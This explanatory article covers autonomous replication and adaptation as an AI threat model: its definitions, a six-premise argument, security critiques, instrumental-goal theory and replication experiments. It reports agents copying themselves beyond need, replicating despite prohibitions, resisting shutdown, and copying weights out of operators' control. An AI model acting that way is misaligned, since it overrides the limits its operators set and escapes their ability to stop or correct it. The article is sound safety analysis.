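# Autonomous replication and adaptation as a threat model for AI: its assumptions and its critics

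## What autonomous replication and adaptation means

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI system to obtain money and computing power, run copies of itself on other machines, and change its approach when a plan fails, all without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) introduced the term. The paper came from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. According to a November 2024 METR post (copy at Longterm Wiki), 27 nations at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit listed ARA among the capabilities that could pose severe risks without safeguards, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added tests of autonomous replication to their safety frameworks.

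An AI system today normally stops when its operator stops paying for the computer or switches it off. The worry about ARA is that a system could pay for its own computer and keep copies elsewhere, so that nobody could switch all of it off. Some researchers treat this as a possible route to catastrophe. Others, including people who have spent their careers breaking into and defending computers, think proponents of this argument overlook how hard the individual steps are.

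### Weights, harnesses and agents

A language model such as GPT-4 or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so much of this subject concerns who has the file and how big it is. GLM-5.2, one of the larger models whose weights are public, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Models with nine billion parameters run on a gaming PC.

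Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and every token takes billions of multiplications. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for drawing images, do many multiplications at once, and data centres full of them do most of the world's inference. Inference without GPUs is possible but can be very slow. Tom's Hardware reports that when researchers at the AI company Anthropic spread a 26-billion-parameter model over fifteen cheap Android TV boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a paragraph of a hundred tokens takes over four minutes. An operator short of hardware can also store the model's weights at lower numerical precision, which shrinks the file but loses some accuracy.

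Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. Customers can use the model this way without having a copy of the weights.

On its own, a model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that lets it run commands and use tools. The model and harness together make an agent. In the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built, the harness sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a description of the available actions. The model writes out its reasoning and then names its next action. The harness carries out that action, for example by running a command or opening a web page, adds the outcome to the history, and sends the whole history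 back to the model for the next step. This continues until the agent reports that it has finished or a person stops it.

A replica is a working copy of an agent on another machine. It needs the model weights, the harness, and hardware powerful enough for inference. Copying the files is easy, but the copy also has to run, and someone or something has to keep paying for the machine.

### The 2023 definition

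Kinniment and colleagues call a system capable of ARA "to the extent that" it can do all of the following on its own:

- earn an income, whether from honest freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it has to trade, into extra computing power;
- set up its own weights and harness (their word is "scaffolding") on machines it has not used before, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

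The fourth ability, the "adaptation" in the name, is easy to underrate. A plan for renting a server can be short, but an agent carrying it out may find that the sign-up page rejects its email address or that the software will not install, and it will not get far unless it can solve such problems. The agents of 2023, which ran on GPT-4 and Claude, failed at this stage. They proposed plausible plans but finished only the easiest of twelve test tasks.

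The list deliberately omits escape. A system can meet the threshold without being able to copy its weights out of its developer's computers, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would bound the risk even after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. If the definition included escape, a company with excellent security could truthfully report that its model fell short, but the report would become worthless once a thief copied the weights, because the company's network security would no longer contain the model. The thief could also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of his choosing, to bring out abilities the company had never seen. An open-weight model has nothing to escape from, because anyone can already download its weights.

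*RepliBench*, a suite of 20 tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines the capability differently. It divides autonomous replication into obtaining the weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining resources, and persistence, meaning that the agent keeps its access to those computers and stays out of human control. Getting the weights past a developer's security is therefore part of the capability. Including this step makes sense for testing whether a particular model could leave a developer's server and operate independently, but less sense for measuring what happens after the weights are out, which was the purpose of the 2023 definition.

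Both groups measure capability, whether a system can do something if it tries, and leave aside propensity, whether it tends to try. A system can therefore be fully capable of ARA and never attempt it. Kinniment and colleagues used models trained to refuse unethical requests. To measure capability alone, a human overseer replaced each refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the agent continue. In one test, which involved a simulated phishing email, the agent refused ten times, in about 6 percent of its actions.

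The capability also belongs to an agent, not to model weights alone. The same model may succeed where it failed before if it is fine-tuned or given a better harness, so Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results put no upper bound on what a given model could do. Their tasks were meant to be easier than ARA. An agent that could survive on its own in the real world should pass most or all of them, so failure is evidence that an agent is not capable of ARA, but an agent that passed them all might still be unable to combine the steps. AISI interprets results from its own test suite the same way.

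The term has been used more loosely since 2023. METR's November 2024 post describes ARA as including the ability to evade shutdown, which the original list does not mention. Zhou and Freeman's Anthropic report, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), describes ARA as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control, and does not mention income or changing strategy. An experiment can fit that description without involving any money, but it would still fall far short of the 2023 definition.

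### What ARA is not

The concept closest to autonomous replication and adaptation is self-replication alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines, including its weights, code and the software it needs to run, without human supervision. This covers roughly one and a half of the four abilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up copies there. This tested installation and a way of getting hardware, but didn't require any agent to earn anything.

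Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems, is neither sufficient nor necessary for ARA. A model might copy its weights to an outside server but never run there because nobody pays the rent. An open-weight model could achieve ARA without exfiltration, since its weights are already public.

Zhou and Freeman define a worm as a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. Worms have existed for decades, and some spread extremely fast. An ordinary worm is small and exploits only the weaknesses its author built it to use. Once defenders fix those, it can't find others. An AI worm would carry its weights with it, or download them from a public site at each stop, and run inference on the machines it had taken over. This would give it some capacity to deal with devices its author never considered, but its payload may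 be many gigabytes. If it could not make money, it would not meet the strict definition of ARA, though that would probably matter little to its victims.

A person might also release a self-copying agent on purpose. METR calls an agent "rogue" only if no human or organisation controls it, regardless of who released it. A criminal who directs a thousand copies has something like a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one person's command, and police can look for the criminal. If he loses the ability to direct or recall the copies, they become rogue. ARA makes both cases possible but is not the same thing as either.

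### Some hard cases

A short script that copies a model to a second server whenever an engineer types a command is not ARA, because a human decides when and where to make the copies, and the script does nothing if the second server is full. The case is less clear when an agent writes the script. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a scenario in which an agent must keep a service running smoothly as demand changes, and tests whether the agent copies itself in the process. An agent that does so has made a choice that the script could not make, but it still runs on a cluster that someone else provides, so the scenario does not test whether it can acquire resources.

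An agent might do freelance work online, pay its server bill every month and never copy itself. It still meets the definition if it could install itself elsewhere, because the definition is about what a system can do. If it could not, it lacks the third ability, however much it earns. Either way, the threat is limited while only one copy exists, because anyone who finds the server can shut the agent down. But if the agent moves to a new server whenever the old one seems at risk, it can also multiply, because moving means copying itself and then deleting the original, and it can skip the deletion.

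The hardest case to classify is an agent that reaches its model through a company's paid API. Its harness, notes and API key are a few small files, which it could copy to a hundred machines in minutes. But it does not hold its own weights, so on a literal reading it cannot install them and therefore cannot achieve ARA. The literal reading makes practical sense because every copy sends its requests to the same company, which can cut them all off. Yet the agents in the 2023 tests were of this kind, since they reached GPT-4 and Claude through APIs. The tests had to measure the third ability indirectly, by asking an agent to install GPT-J, an older open model, on a rented server, or to write a new agent that called OpenAI's API. An agent that depends on an API might also rent hardware, download an open-weight model and continue on that. The company could then no longer stop it, though whether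 the result is a copy or a successor is partly a matter of definition.

The experiments raise the same question about the word "own." Tom's Hardware points out that in Zhou and Freeman's network test, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target because the targets could not hold GLM-5.2. Air and colleagues likewise had some commercial models install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model. These cases are evidence that a model can install another model, but the models did not reproduce themselves. This difference matters most when a model capable enough to do the installing is too large for the machines it can reach.

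### The argument in six premises

Meeting the definition is not yet a catastrophe. The argument from ARA to catastrophe needs more, and it is easier to assess in pieces:

1. Some AI system has a motive, or an instruction, to replicate.
2. It can install and run itself on new machines.
3. It can earn the money to pay for its computing power, or
4. it can seize computing power by breaking into other people's machines.
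5. The copies outlast attempts to remove them.
6. The surviving population is dangerous.

Premises 3 and 4 are alternatives, since a system can earn money to rent hardware, hijack hardware, or do some of both. Either premise can involve crime. A system that extorts money and uses it to rent servers falls under premise 3, while premise 4 covers taking over the machines themselves.

The rest are all necessary. Without premise 1 the capability goes unused, and without premise 2 there is no second copy. Premise 5 is clearest as a reproduction number, a term borrowed from epidemiology, which here means the average number of new replicas that one replica produces before somebody removes it. A population grows only when this number exceeds one, so defenders can stop the growth without catching every copy. At 1.2, a hundred replicas become about 620 after ten generations, while at 0.8 they dwindle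 to about eleven. If premise 6 is false, the surviving copies are only a nuisance; AISI gives a particularly malignant spam bot as the mild end of the range. Kinniment and colleagues had a more serious concern, that nobody could put limits on what thousands or millions of copies might achieve with years of running time, including building better versions of themselves.

If the premises were independent of one another, with probabilities p₁ to p₆, the chance that the whole argument holds would be

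p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + p₄ − p₃p₄) × p₅ × p₆.

If every term is set to one half, purely as an illustration, the result is a little under 5 percent, so a chain of plausible steps may be improbable as a whole. Defeating premise 3 alone also weakens the argument less than defeating premise 5 alone, because the argument can still rely on premise 4. But the premises are not independent. The skill that gets an agent into other people's machines probably also helps it hide there, so premises 4 and 5 are likely to become true together, and multiplying separate guesses would then understate the risk. The argument also doesn't need most AI systems to satisfy premise 1, since one might be enough.

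Of the premises listed, the 2023 definition covers only 2 and 3. It includes the ability to change strategy, which is useful almost everywhere, but it does not address motive, removal or harm. Meeting the ARA threshold is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is not the same as posing a threat. A system could meet the definition in full without hurting anyone, and one that spread only by break-ins could do great damage without being able to make money, which is the definition's first item.

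### Rohlf's objection

*AI Replication*, an essay Chris Rohlf published on his personal site, Root Cause, on 19 October 2024, is one of the more developed criticisms from the security side. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where he is a non-resident research fellow, Rohlf has worked in cybersecurity since 2003, including on finding and exploiting software flaws. *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces him as a security engineer at Meta. He has also sat on the content review board of Black Hat, a leading security conference, since 2012, according to his site.

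He argues that fears of ARA are "rarely grounded in analysis of computer science fundamentals", in the study of comparable autonomous systems and what constrained them, or in economics. The comparable systems he has in mind are mainly worms, which replicated across the internet without human help but still became rarer. His essay tries to supply this analysis. It begins with the resources an agent would need and considers legitimate work, cybercrime and break-ins as ways to get them. It then covers the history of worms, how operators confine agents, and how defenders could use the same AI capabilities. Most of the essay is about premises 3 and 4. He spends very little time on whether a surviving population would be dangerous.

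Asking the reader to "suspend reality for a moment", he grants premise 1 for the sake of argument: a capable agent might reason that hardware and software fail, and copy its workload to guard against that. He still doubts the theory that AI systems tend to seek power. He barely disputes premise 2, treating replication mainly as a problem of getting suitable hardware. He goes further on premise 3, since he thinks legitimate online work would probably earn enough to keep an agent running, though not enough to train new models. He considers break-ins possible for future models but beyond the ability of those of 2024.

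He judges the likelihood of autonomous replication to be "extremely low in the short to medium term", citing the secure design of the systems that confine agents and the limited abilities of the models. But he then supports this with a sentence about what an AI would need to "genuinely seize control", a far more demanding outcome than replication. An agent could keep a few hundred copies running on rented servers without controlling much else.

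Less than four weeks later, METR published its post, which concluded that there seem to be no decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying to a large scale. The post and Rohlf's essay conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. METR asked what could stop agents that were already capable enough, and its own researchers disagreed about how likely minimally capable agents were to reach a dangerous scale. Rohlf considered whether such agents would appear and get loose soon. He put no dates on "short to medium term", and his argument about the models' abilities is now dated. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate end to end in simplified tests, which Rohlf's essay treats as out of reach for the models of its day. His other argument depends on sandboxes, the isolated environments that keep a program from affecting anything outside.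 Rohlf calls it "perfectly safe" to let an agent run arbitrary code when the right isolation is in place, which leaves open how often operators get the isolation right.

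## Why an AI system would copy itself

The first premise in the argument from ARA to catastrophe is that some AI system has a motive, or an instruction, to replicate. The best-known argument for this premise is that a capable system could develop the motive from almost any other goal, because copies are useful, so its developer would not have to build it in. Philosophers call this an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as a person saves money to buy a house. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake.

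### The instrumental-goal argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives". He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

In a talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. He predicts that it would resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines, and copy itself. It would do this even without a fear of death, because it can't win games while unplugged, so plans that keep it running score better than plans in which it stops.

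Omohundro extends his argument from the chess robot to AI systems in general with a theorem from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids this kind of waste only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a single score, its utility function. (Expected value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.) Omohundro thinks a system able to improve itself would find and remove its own inconsistencies, and so become such a maximiser. An agent that runs on fixed weights does not go through that process, so whether it behaves like a maximiser depends on its training.

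In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues more generally that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. He adds that, unlike a person, a program that can make exact duplicates of itself need not preserve any particular machine or copy, because it has reason to protect only its goal. A chess program would lose little by being switched off if a perfect duplicate were running elsewhere.

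Omohundro gives two reasons for an AI system to copy itself, and they lead to very different numbers of copies. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explains that copies guard against damage, and that they do so best when they are far apart, because damage is usually local. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that copying can also increase output. If an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it can play more chess by copying itself, then it should try to copy itself.

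### Copies as backups

The insurance argument is the part that Rohlf grants: an agent might replicate its workload to guard against hardware and software failures.

Rohlf gives no model or numbers for this reasoning, but a simple illustration shows how much each extra copy would help. Suppose each copy independently fails with probability p before the work is done, and one surviving copy is enough to finish it. All n copies fail with probability pⁿ, so the work succeeds with probability 1 − pⁿ. Adding one more copy raises that probability by pⁿ(1 − p), because the new copy matters only if all the others fail and it survives.

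In the table, p is 5 percent and the goal is worth $1,000. The last column adds a 10 percent chance that the operator switches everything off, a possibility discussed below.

| Copies | Expected value | Gain from the last copy | Expected value if the operator may switch everything off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $950.00 | – | $855.00 |
| 2 | $997.50 | $47.50 | $897.75 |
| 3 | $999.88 | $2.38 | $899.89 |
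| 4 | $999.99 | $0.12 | $899.99 |

If each copy has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, each new copy adds one-twentieth as much expected value as the one before. If a copy costs a dollar to run, the agent should stop at three copies for a $1,000 goal and five for a million-dollar goal. Even if every copy had a 50 percent chance of failing, the $1,000 goal would justify no more than nine. The risk of hardware failure is therefore a reason to keep a few backups, and they may not need to be running, since a saved file that someone can restart gives much of the same protection.

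A defender of Omohundro could answer that the gain from another copy never quite reaches zero, so an agent would never stop copying itself if copying had no downside. But even copying onto a hijacked machine has one, because each break-in gives someone another chance to notice. If making the third copy raised the chance of losing everything from zero to 1 percent, the agent would be about $7.60 worse off for making it.

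The output argument has no such built-in limit. A hundred copies can play a hundred times as much chess, so the gain per copy does not shrink, and an agent with an open-ended goal would stop copying itself only when the resources needed for another copy outweighed the value of its work. The argument therefore depends on the goal being open-ended, and most jobs that people give to agents have an end. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would be irrational for that agent because it would delay the milk. Spending an afternoon setting up copies would be irrational for the same reason.

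### When the operator is the risk

The calculation so far assumes that copies fail independently. Often they don't. If an operator runs all the copies, the operator can switch them all off at once. Call the probability of that q. The chance of success is then

(1 − q)(1 − pⁿ),

and it can never exceed 1 − q, however large n is. With q at 10 percent, no number of copies is worth more than $900. The same formula covers a bug that all the copies share. Identical agents given the same input will tend to make the same mistake, so copying is good protection against a dead disk and poor protection against the software failures that Rohlf mentions alongside it.

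The agent does have a reason to leave if the operator cannot reach a copy outside. With one copy inside and one outside, the expected value is $992.75, about $95 more than with two copies inside.

That $95 also depends on the agent treating the operator's decision to stop it as a loss, like a power cut. If its goal is instead to finish the job only as long as the operator wants it finished, then finishing after a shutdown is worth nothing to it, and a copy outside the security boundary is worth exactly as much as a copy inside. An agent would therefore go from keeping backups to escaping only if it resisted shutdown, and an ordinary concern for reliability would not make it do so. Rohlf passes over this step quickly. He suggests that an agent able to run arbitrary code might treat crossing a security boundary as one more way to guard against faults, but an agent that accepted its operator's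 limits could get nearly all of that protection from two or three copies within them.

Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because playing chess is its only goal. He says it would kill to stay switched on, since its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. He does not claim that every AI system must be like this, and he recommends building systems with cooperative goals, which amounts to adding terms such as a penalty for murder. So the dispute is less about his logic than about how often training will produce an agent that lacks such terms.

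Retraining also gives an AI system a reason to copy itself exactly, and a stronger one than hardware failure does, because retraining can change its goals. Bostrom regards preserving one's final goals as in a sense more fundamental than survival, since an agent whose goals change stops working toward the old ones even if it keeps running. A copy of the weights on someone else's server would keep the old goals. This argument again assumes that the system objects to its operator's decisions.

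### From useful to likely

Two philosophers have attacked an inference in Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with a wide range of goals. Gallow replies that being a billionaire would help him too, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on the effort and risk involved and on the alternatives.

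To test the second half of the thesis, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown, and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two acts, her desires are then equally likely to favour either one. If she had to choose whether to copy herself, and knew of no later choices, she would be as likely to do it as not.

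With three or more options, some acts become likelier than others. Write D(W) for how much Sia likes a possible outcome W, and P(W) for the probability of that outcome if she performs a given act. The act's expected value to her is the sum of D(W) × P(W) over all outcomes. If her liking for each outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, then the act's expected value has standard deviation

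σ × √(ΣP(W)²).

If an act is certain to lead to one outcome, its value has the full spread, σ. If it could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes, its value has half that spread, because high and low values partly cancel when averaged. Acts with a wider spread are more likely to be either the best or the worst option. Sia is therefore slightly more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

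He finds two other tendencies. Sia leans toward acts that allow more choices later, and in many decisions she leans toward keeping her current desires. To illustrate the second, suppose that if she keeps her desires she can pick either of two prizes, and if she changes them she will certainly take the first. There are then three possible outcomes, two in which she keeps her desires and one in which she changes them. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

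Gallow finds no general tendency toward self-preservation. In one example, an agent with random desires can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The agent is more likely to play, because more of its possible plans begin that way.

These results give mixed support to the idea that an AI system would copy itself. Copies make a particular task more likely to succeed, but uncontrolled copies of a powerful agent would also make the future harder to predict, so copying may leave more to chance overall. The tendency to keep desires supports the idea more clearly, because a hidden copy is a way to keep them.

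Gallow concludes that none of this makes catastrophe the default outcome, but that is a separate question from whether premise 1 is true. ARA needs only one system with the motive, so a 50% chance of copying in a choice between two options would be alarming. Real agents have far more than two options, which makes any particular one less likely, but their desires are also not random. Gallow grants that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire. Whether that training encourages copying depends on the task and on what else the training rewards.

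In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

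Some researchers have tried to prove that we should expect agents to seek power. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who aim to show that in a certain sense most reward functions (rules that score an agent's outcomes) favour keeping options open. Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that leading theorems of this type face serious problems, and in his later paper he denies that they establish the strongest claim.

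Premise 1 requires only that an agent copy itself out of its operator's control; premise 6 covers the amount of harm. An agent that pursued nothing beyond a few hidden copies of itself would be enough, so premise 1 could be true even if Thorstad is right about world domination. His bank example does count against premise 1, however. An agent may stand to gain from a copy outside its operator's control and still not make one, because it gives weight to the operator's permission.

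Thorstad thinks language models do give weight to moral considerations. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do forty steps into a task when nobody has raised the question. Thorstad also says that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal is nearly as extreme as a catastrophe would require. The usual examples are minor, such as an agent trained to open chests with keys that went on collecting keys it had no use for. But an agent that learned to value staying in operation a little too much might copy itself without being extreme in any other way.

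### Whether an agent would trust its copies

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024) uses the standard arguments for AI risk to dispute one of their conclusions, that an AI system would want to improve itself. If people should worry about building an AI system more capable than themselves whose goals they can't guarantee, then an AI system should worry about building one too. In his example, a system that makes paper clips builds a stronger system to collect steel for it, and the stronger system starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on.

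Salib argues that copying the maker's programmed objective into the successor would not solve this problem, because training may instil something slightly different. A system rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same objective, might find that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would then be a failure by the first system's standards, even though it makes more paper clips. Salib expects systems to be able to see this danger before they can solve it, and so to put off improving themselves.

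An exact copy avoids much of the problem because it involves no new training and has the same goals as the original. Salib acknowledges this but gives two reasons for caution. First, large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. Second, the goals may refer to the agent that has them. If the original's goal is that *it* should bend as much metal as possible, the copy's goal is that the *copy* should do so, which makes them rivals. Salib thinks self-referring goals are the likely default, since training usually rewards a system only for what that system does.

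If he is right about that, the backup argument fails as well, because a copy that finishes the work after the original has crashed achieves nothing by the original's standards. But it is far from clear that he is right. A coding agent rewarded whenever a program passes its tests might learn to value being the one that passes them, or it might learn to value working programs, whoever writes them. It would have a use for copies only if it learned the second goal, and it isn't obvious which one training favours.

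Salib's argument applies much more strongly when the new system is not an exact copy. In some of the experiments mentioned earlier, a large model installed a smaller or different one because its own weights would not fit or were not available. A model that did this of its own accord would be entrusting its goal to a system that might not share it. The argument also applies to adaptation, because the 2023 definition of ARA includes the ability to improve. A population of models could copy itself freely while every member had reason to avoid improving.

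### Talk of wanting

One could object that an argument using words like "want", "fear" and "survival" treats software as a person. Bostrom anticipates this objection and warns against assuming that AI systems have human motives. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people with an income have good reason to fill out a tax return, he points out, but nobody has a drive to do it. Salib says his references to AI systems' fears and reasons can be read as metaphor, because his argument requires only that the systems act as if they had them.

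It may not be useful to describe a language-model agent as having one stable goal. Gallow mentions that plenty of technology does its job without wanting anything, and asks why smarter technology should be different. If an agent's behaviour changes with the wording of its instructions, a theory about maximisers with fixed goals will not predict it well. But a system can spread without having a goal in the full sense, as computer worms do. An agent that adds a replica whenever a number on a dashboard turns red could cause trouble just by repeating that response. What agents do is therefore better evidence of whether they will copy themselves than whether they have desires.

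### What agents do when nobody tells them to copy

The most detailed evidence comes from *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that tested whether agents would replicate without being explicitly told to. The researchers ran each agent as a service on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines and can start more replicas on command. They gave each of 21 models ten trials in each of two settings, counting some models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

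In the first setting, the agent had to keep its service's response time acceptable as demand rose. The prompt did not mention copying, but starting more replicas was the obvious fix. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often an agent exceeded three instances, the number the job required, and called this the overuse rate. Claude Sonnet 4 created two new replicas in every trial and never exceeded three instances. Qwen-2.5-72B exceeded three every time and created 66 replicas in ten trials.

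Zhang and colleagues report that over half of the agents show a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. That share depends on how often an agent must overshoot to be counted. In the first setting, 14 of the 21 entries overshot at least once, but only seven did so in half or more of their trials.

The second setting produced larger effects. An automatic process kept shutting down the agent's replicas to free resources, while the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4's overuse rate went from zero to 90 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged nine replicas a trial, but there were only ten trials and the results varied widely, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under three to over fifteen.

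Agents that created replicas were carrying out their assignment, so this should not be read as evidence of a will to survive. The prompt gave each agent the primary mission of keeping its service continuously available and required it to take appropriate measures if the number of instances fell. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a full success only if the agent set up a new, separate deployment outside the one being shut down. For the commercial models, a new replica also contained only the harness and its settings, because the model itself could be reached only through an API.

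The excess copying in the first setting seems to come more from acting too quickly than from a goal of making more copies. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B started a second replica, saw that the service was still overloaded, and checked whether the new replica was working before adding more. With reasoning turned off, it tended to go straight to a larger number, and its overuse rate rose from 50 to 70 percent. The results also reflect capability as well as propensity, since some models with low overuse rates may have lacked the skill to copy themselves. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, never managed to create a replica.

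In the first of two variations that come closer to testing motive, Zhang and colleagues told the agents that they were not permitted to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then replicated in two trials out of ten, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models as a group stopped, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still replicating in every trial. An agent that makes forbidden copies to finish a job is more worrying than one that makes too many permitted copies, although two replicas on a test cluster fall far short of an escape.

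The second variation kept the prohibition and added a threat that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. o4-mini replicated in three of ten trials instead of two, and overshot in two instead of none. Zhang and colleagues see a concerning tendency to ignore limits when self-preservation is at stake. But differences this small could easily be chance, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did not replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives the same figures for o4-mini, but it comes from an overlapping group of researchers and does not count as a second experiment.

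Other evidence on whether AI systems would try to copy themselves is more limited. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. In artificial laboratory scenarios where a model's goal conflicted with its developers' plans, some models have tried to copy what they took to be their own weights. A March 2026 report described ROME, an agent from Alibaba, mining cryptocurrency. This is relevant to whether an agent will seek resources that nobody assigned to it, which is part of the instrumental-goal argument, but an agent can mine without copying itself.

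Agents will copy themselves when copying is a natural way to do what someone asked, and some will do it even after being told not to. This supports the narrow version of premise 1, in which replication is a side effect of getting a job done. There is much less evidence that an agent would set out to leave its operator unprompted.

### When a person supplies the motive

A person can also tell an agent to replicate, which would satisfy premise 1 without the instrumental-goal argument. Salib, who doubts that AI systems would choose to improve themselves, still lists deliberate misuse by humans among the remaining dangers. In the experiments where agents broke into test machines and installed copies, researchers had set them that task.

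A commercial model may refuse an instruction to copy itself, and the company behind it can cut off the user's account. Someone with an open-weight model can train away the refusals and doesn't need an account. Only one criminal, vandal or careless experimenter among everyone able to download a capable model has to give the instruction, so premise 1 becomes close to certain once such models can replicate. In the earlier illustration, every premise had a probability of one half, so the chance that at least one of premises 3 and 4 would hold was three-quarters. Raising the probability of premise 1 to one and leaving the others unchanged doubles the overall probability, from about 4.7 percent to about 9.4 percent.

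If the argument depends on a person misusing a model, it no longer supports the idea that any sufficiently capable AI system will tend to spread by itself, and it has little bearing on a well-guarded model that nobody has misused. The danger comes from models that a malicious or reckless person can obtain, so access to weights matters more than the theory of instrumental goals.

An agent that makes backup copies of itself to protect a $1,000 task has little reason to make a fourth. If someone instructs it to replicate as a goal in itself, that limit disappears, because the thousandth copy counts for as much as the second. The agent then has reason to keep copying itself for as long as it can find machines to run on.

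## What replication experiments have shown

Premise 2 of the argument is that an agent can install and run itself on another machine. Without this ability, it could not replicate even if it had a motive or an instruction to do so. Since 2023, researchers have tested this premise by telling agents to replicate, or to do part of the task, and counting how often they succeed. Success has become much more common, but the tests have counted very different things as success, from copying a model to another file system to spreading through a small network. In every test described here, the researchers supplied something that an agent on its own would have had to find.

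### From separate tasks to whole copies

The 2023 tests stopped well short of replication. Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents twelve separate tasks, with people overseeing the runs. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, so there was little point in combining the tasks into one test. An agent that can't reliably set up a program on one rented server won't manage to pay for the server, install itself there and repeat the process.

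In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that two AI agents had made full copies of themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the agents ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Both models are open-weight, so the agents could copy their own weights, unlike the GPT-4 and Claude agents of 2023. The researchers gave each agent a harness with tools for operating the computer and told it to replicate. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine.

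When files were missing or programs conflicted, the agents often shut down the conflicting program, restarted the system, or searched it for useful information. The agents of 2023 had mostly failed at this kind of small-scale adaptation.

But the researchers had already provided the hardware and given the agents access to the place where the copy would go. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a LessWrong forum post, calls the task rather trivial. An agent could finish it in roughly thirty steps, mostly writing code and typing commands, which language models do well. The post also says that the system did not meet the ARA threshold. The 2023 definition requires an agent to acquire resources, and these agents could hardly have met it because the task gave them no opportunity to earn income or obtain computing power.

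With only ten trials per model, the success rates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 24 to 76 percent for five successes in ten trials and about 60 to 98 percent for nine. These intervals overlap, so the result is good evidence that both models could do the task but weak evidence about which was better at it.

The Fudan researchers described two further scenarios. In one, the agent was supposed to notice an impending shutdown and copy itself before it happened. In the other, it was supposed to pass on the instruction to replicate, so that each copy would make another. The second matters more for ARA because a replica that never replicates adds only one to the population. One criticism in the LessWrong post is that it isn't clear how often either scenario worked.

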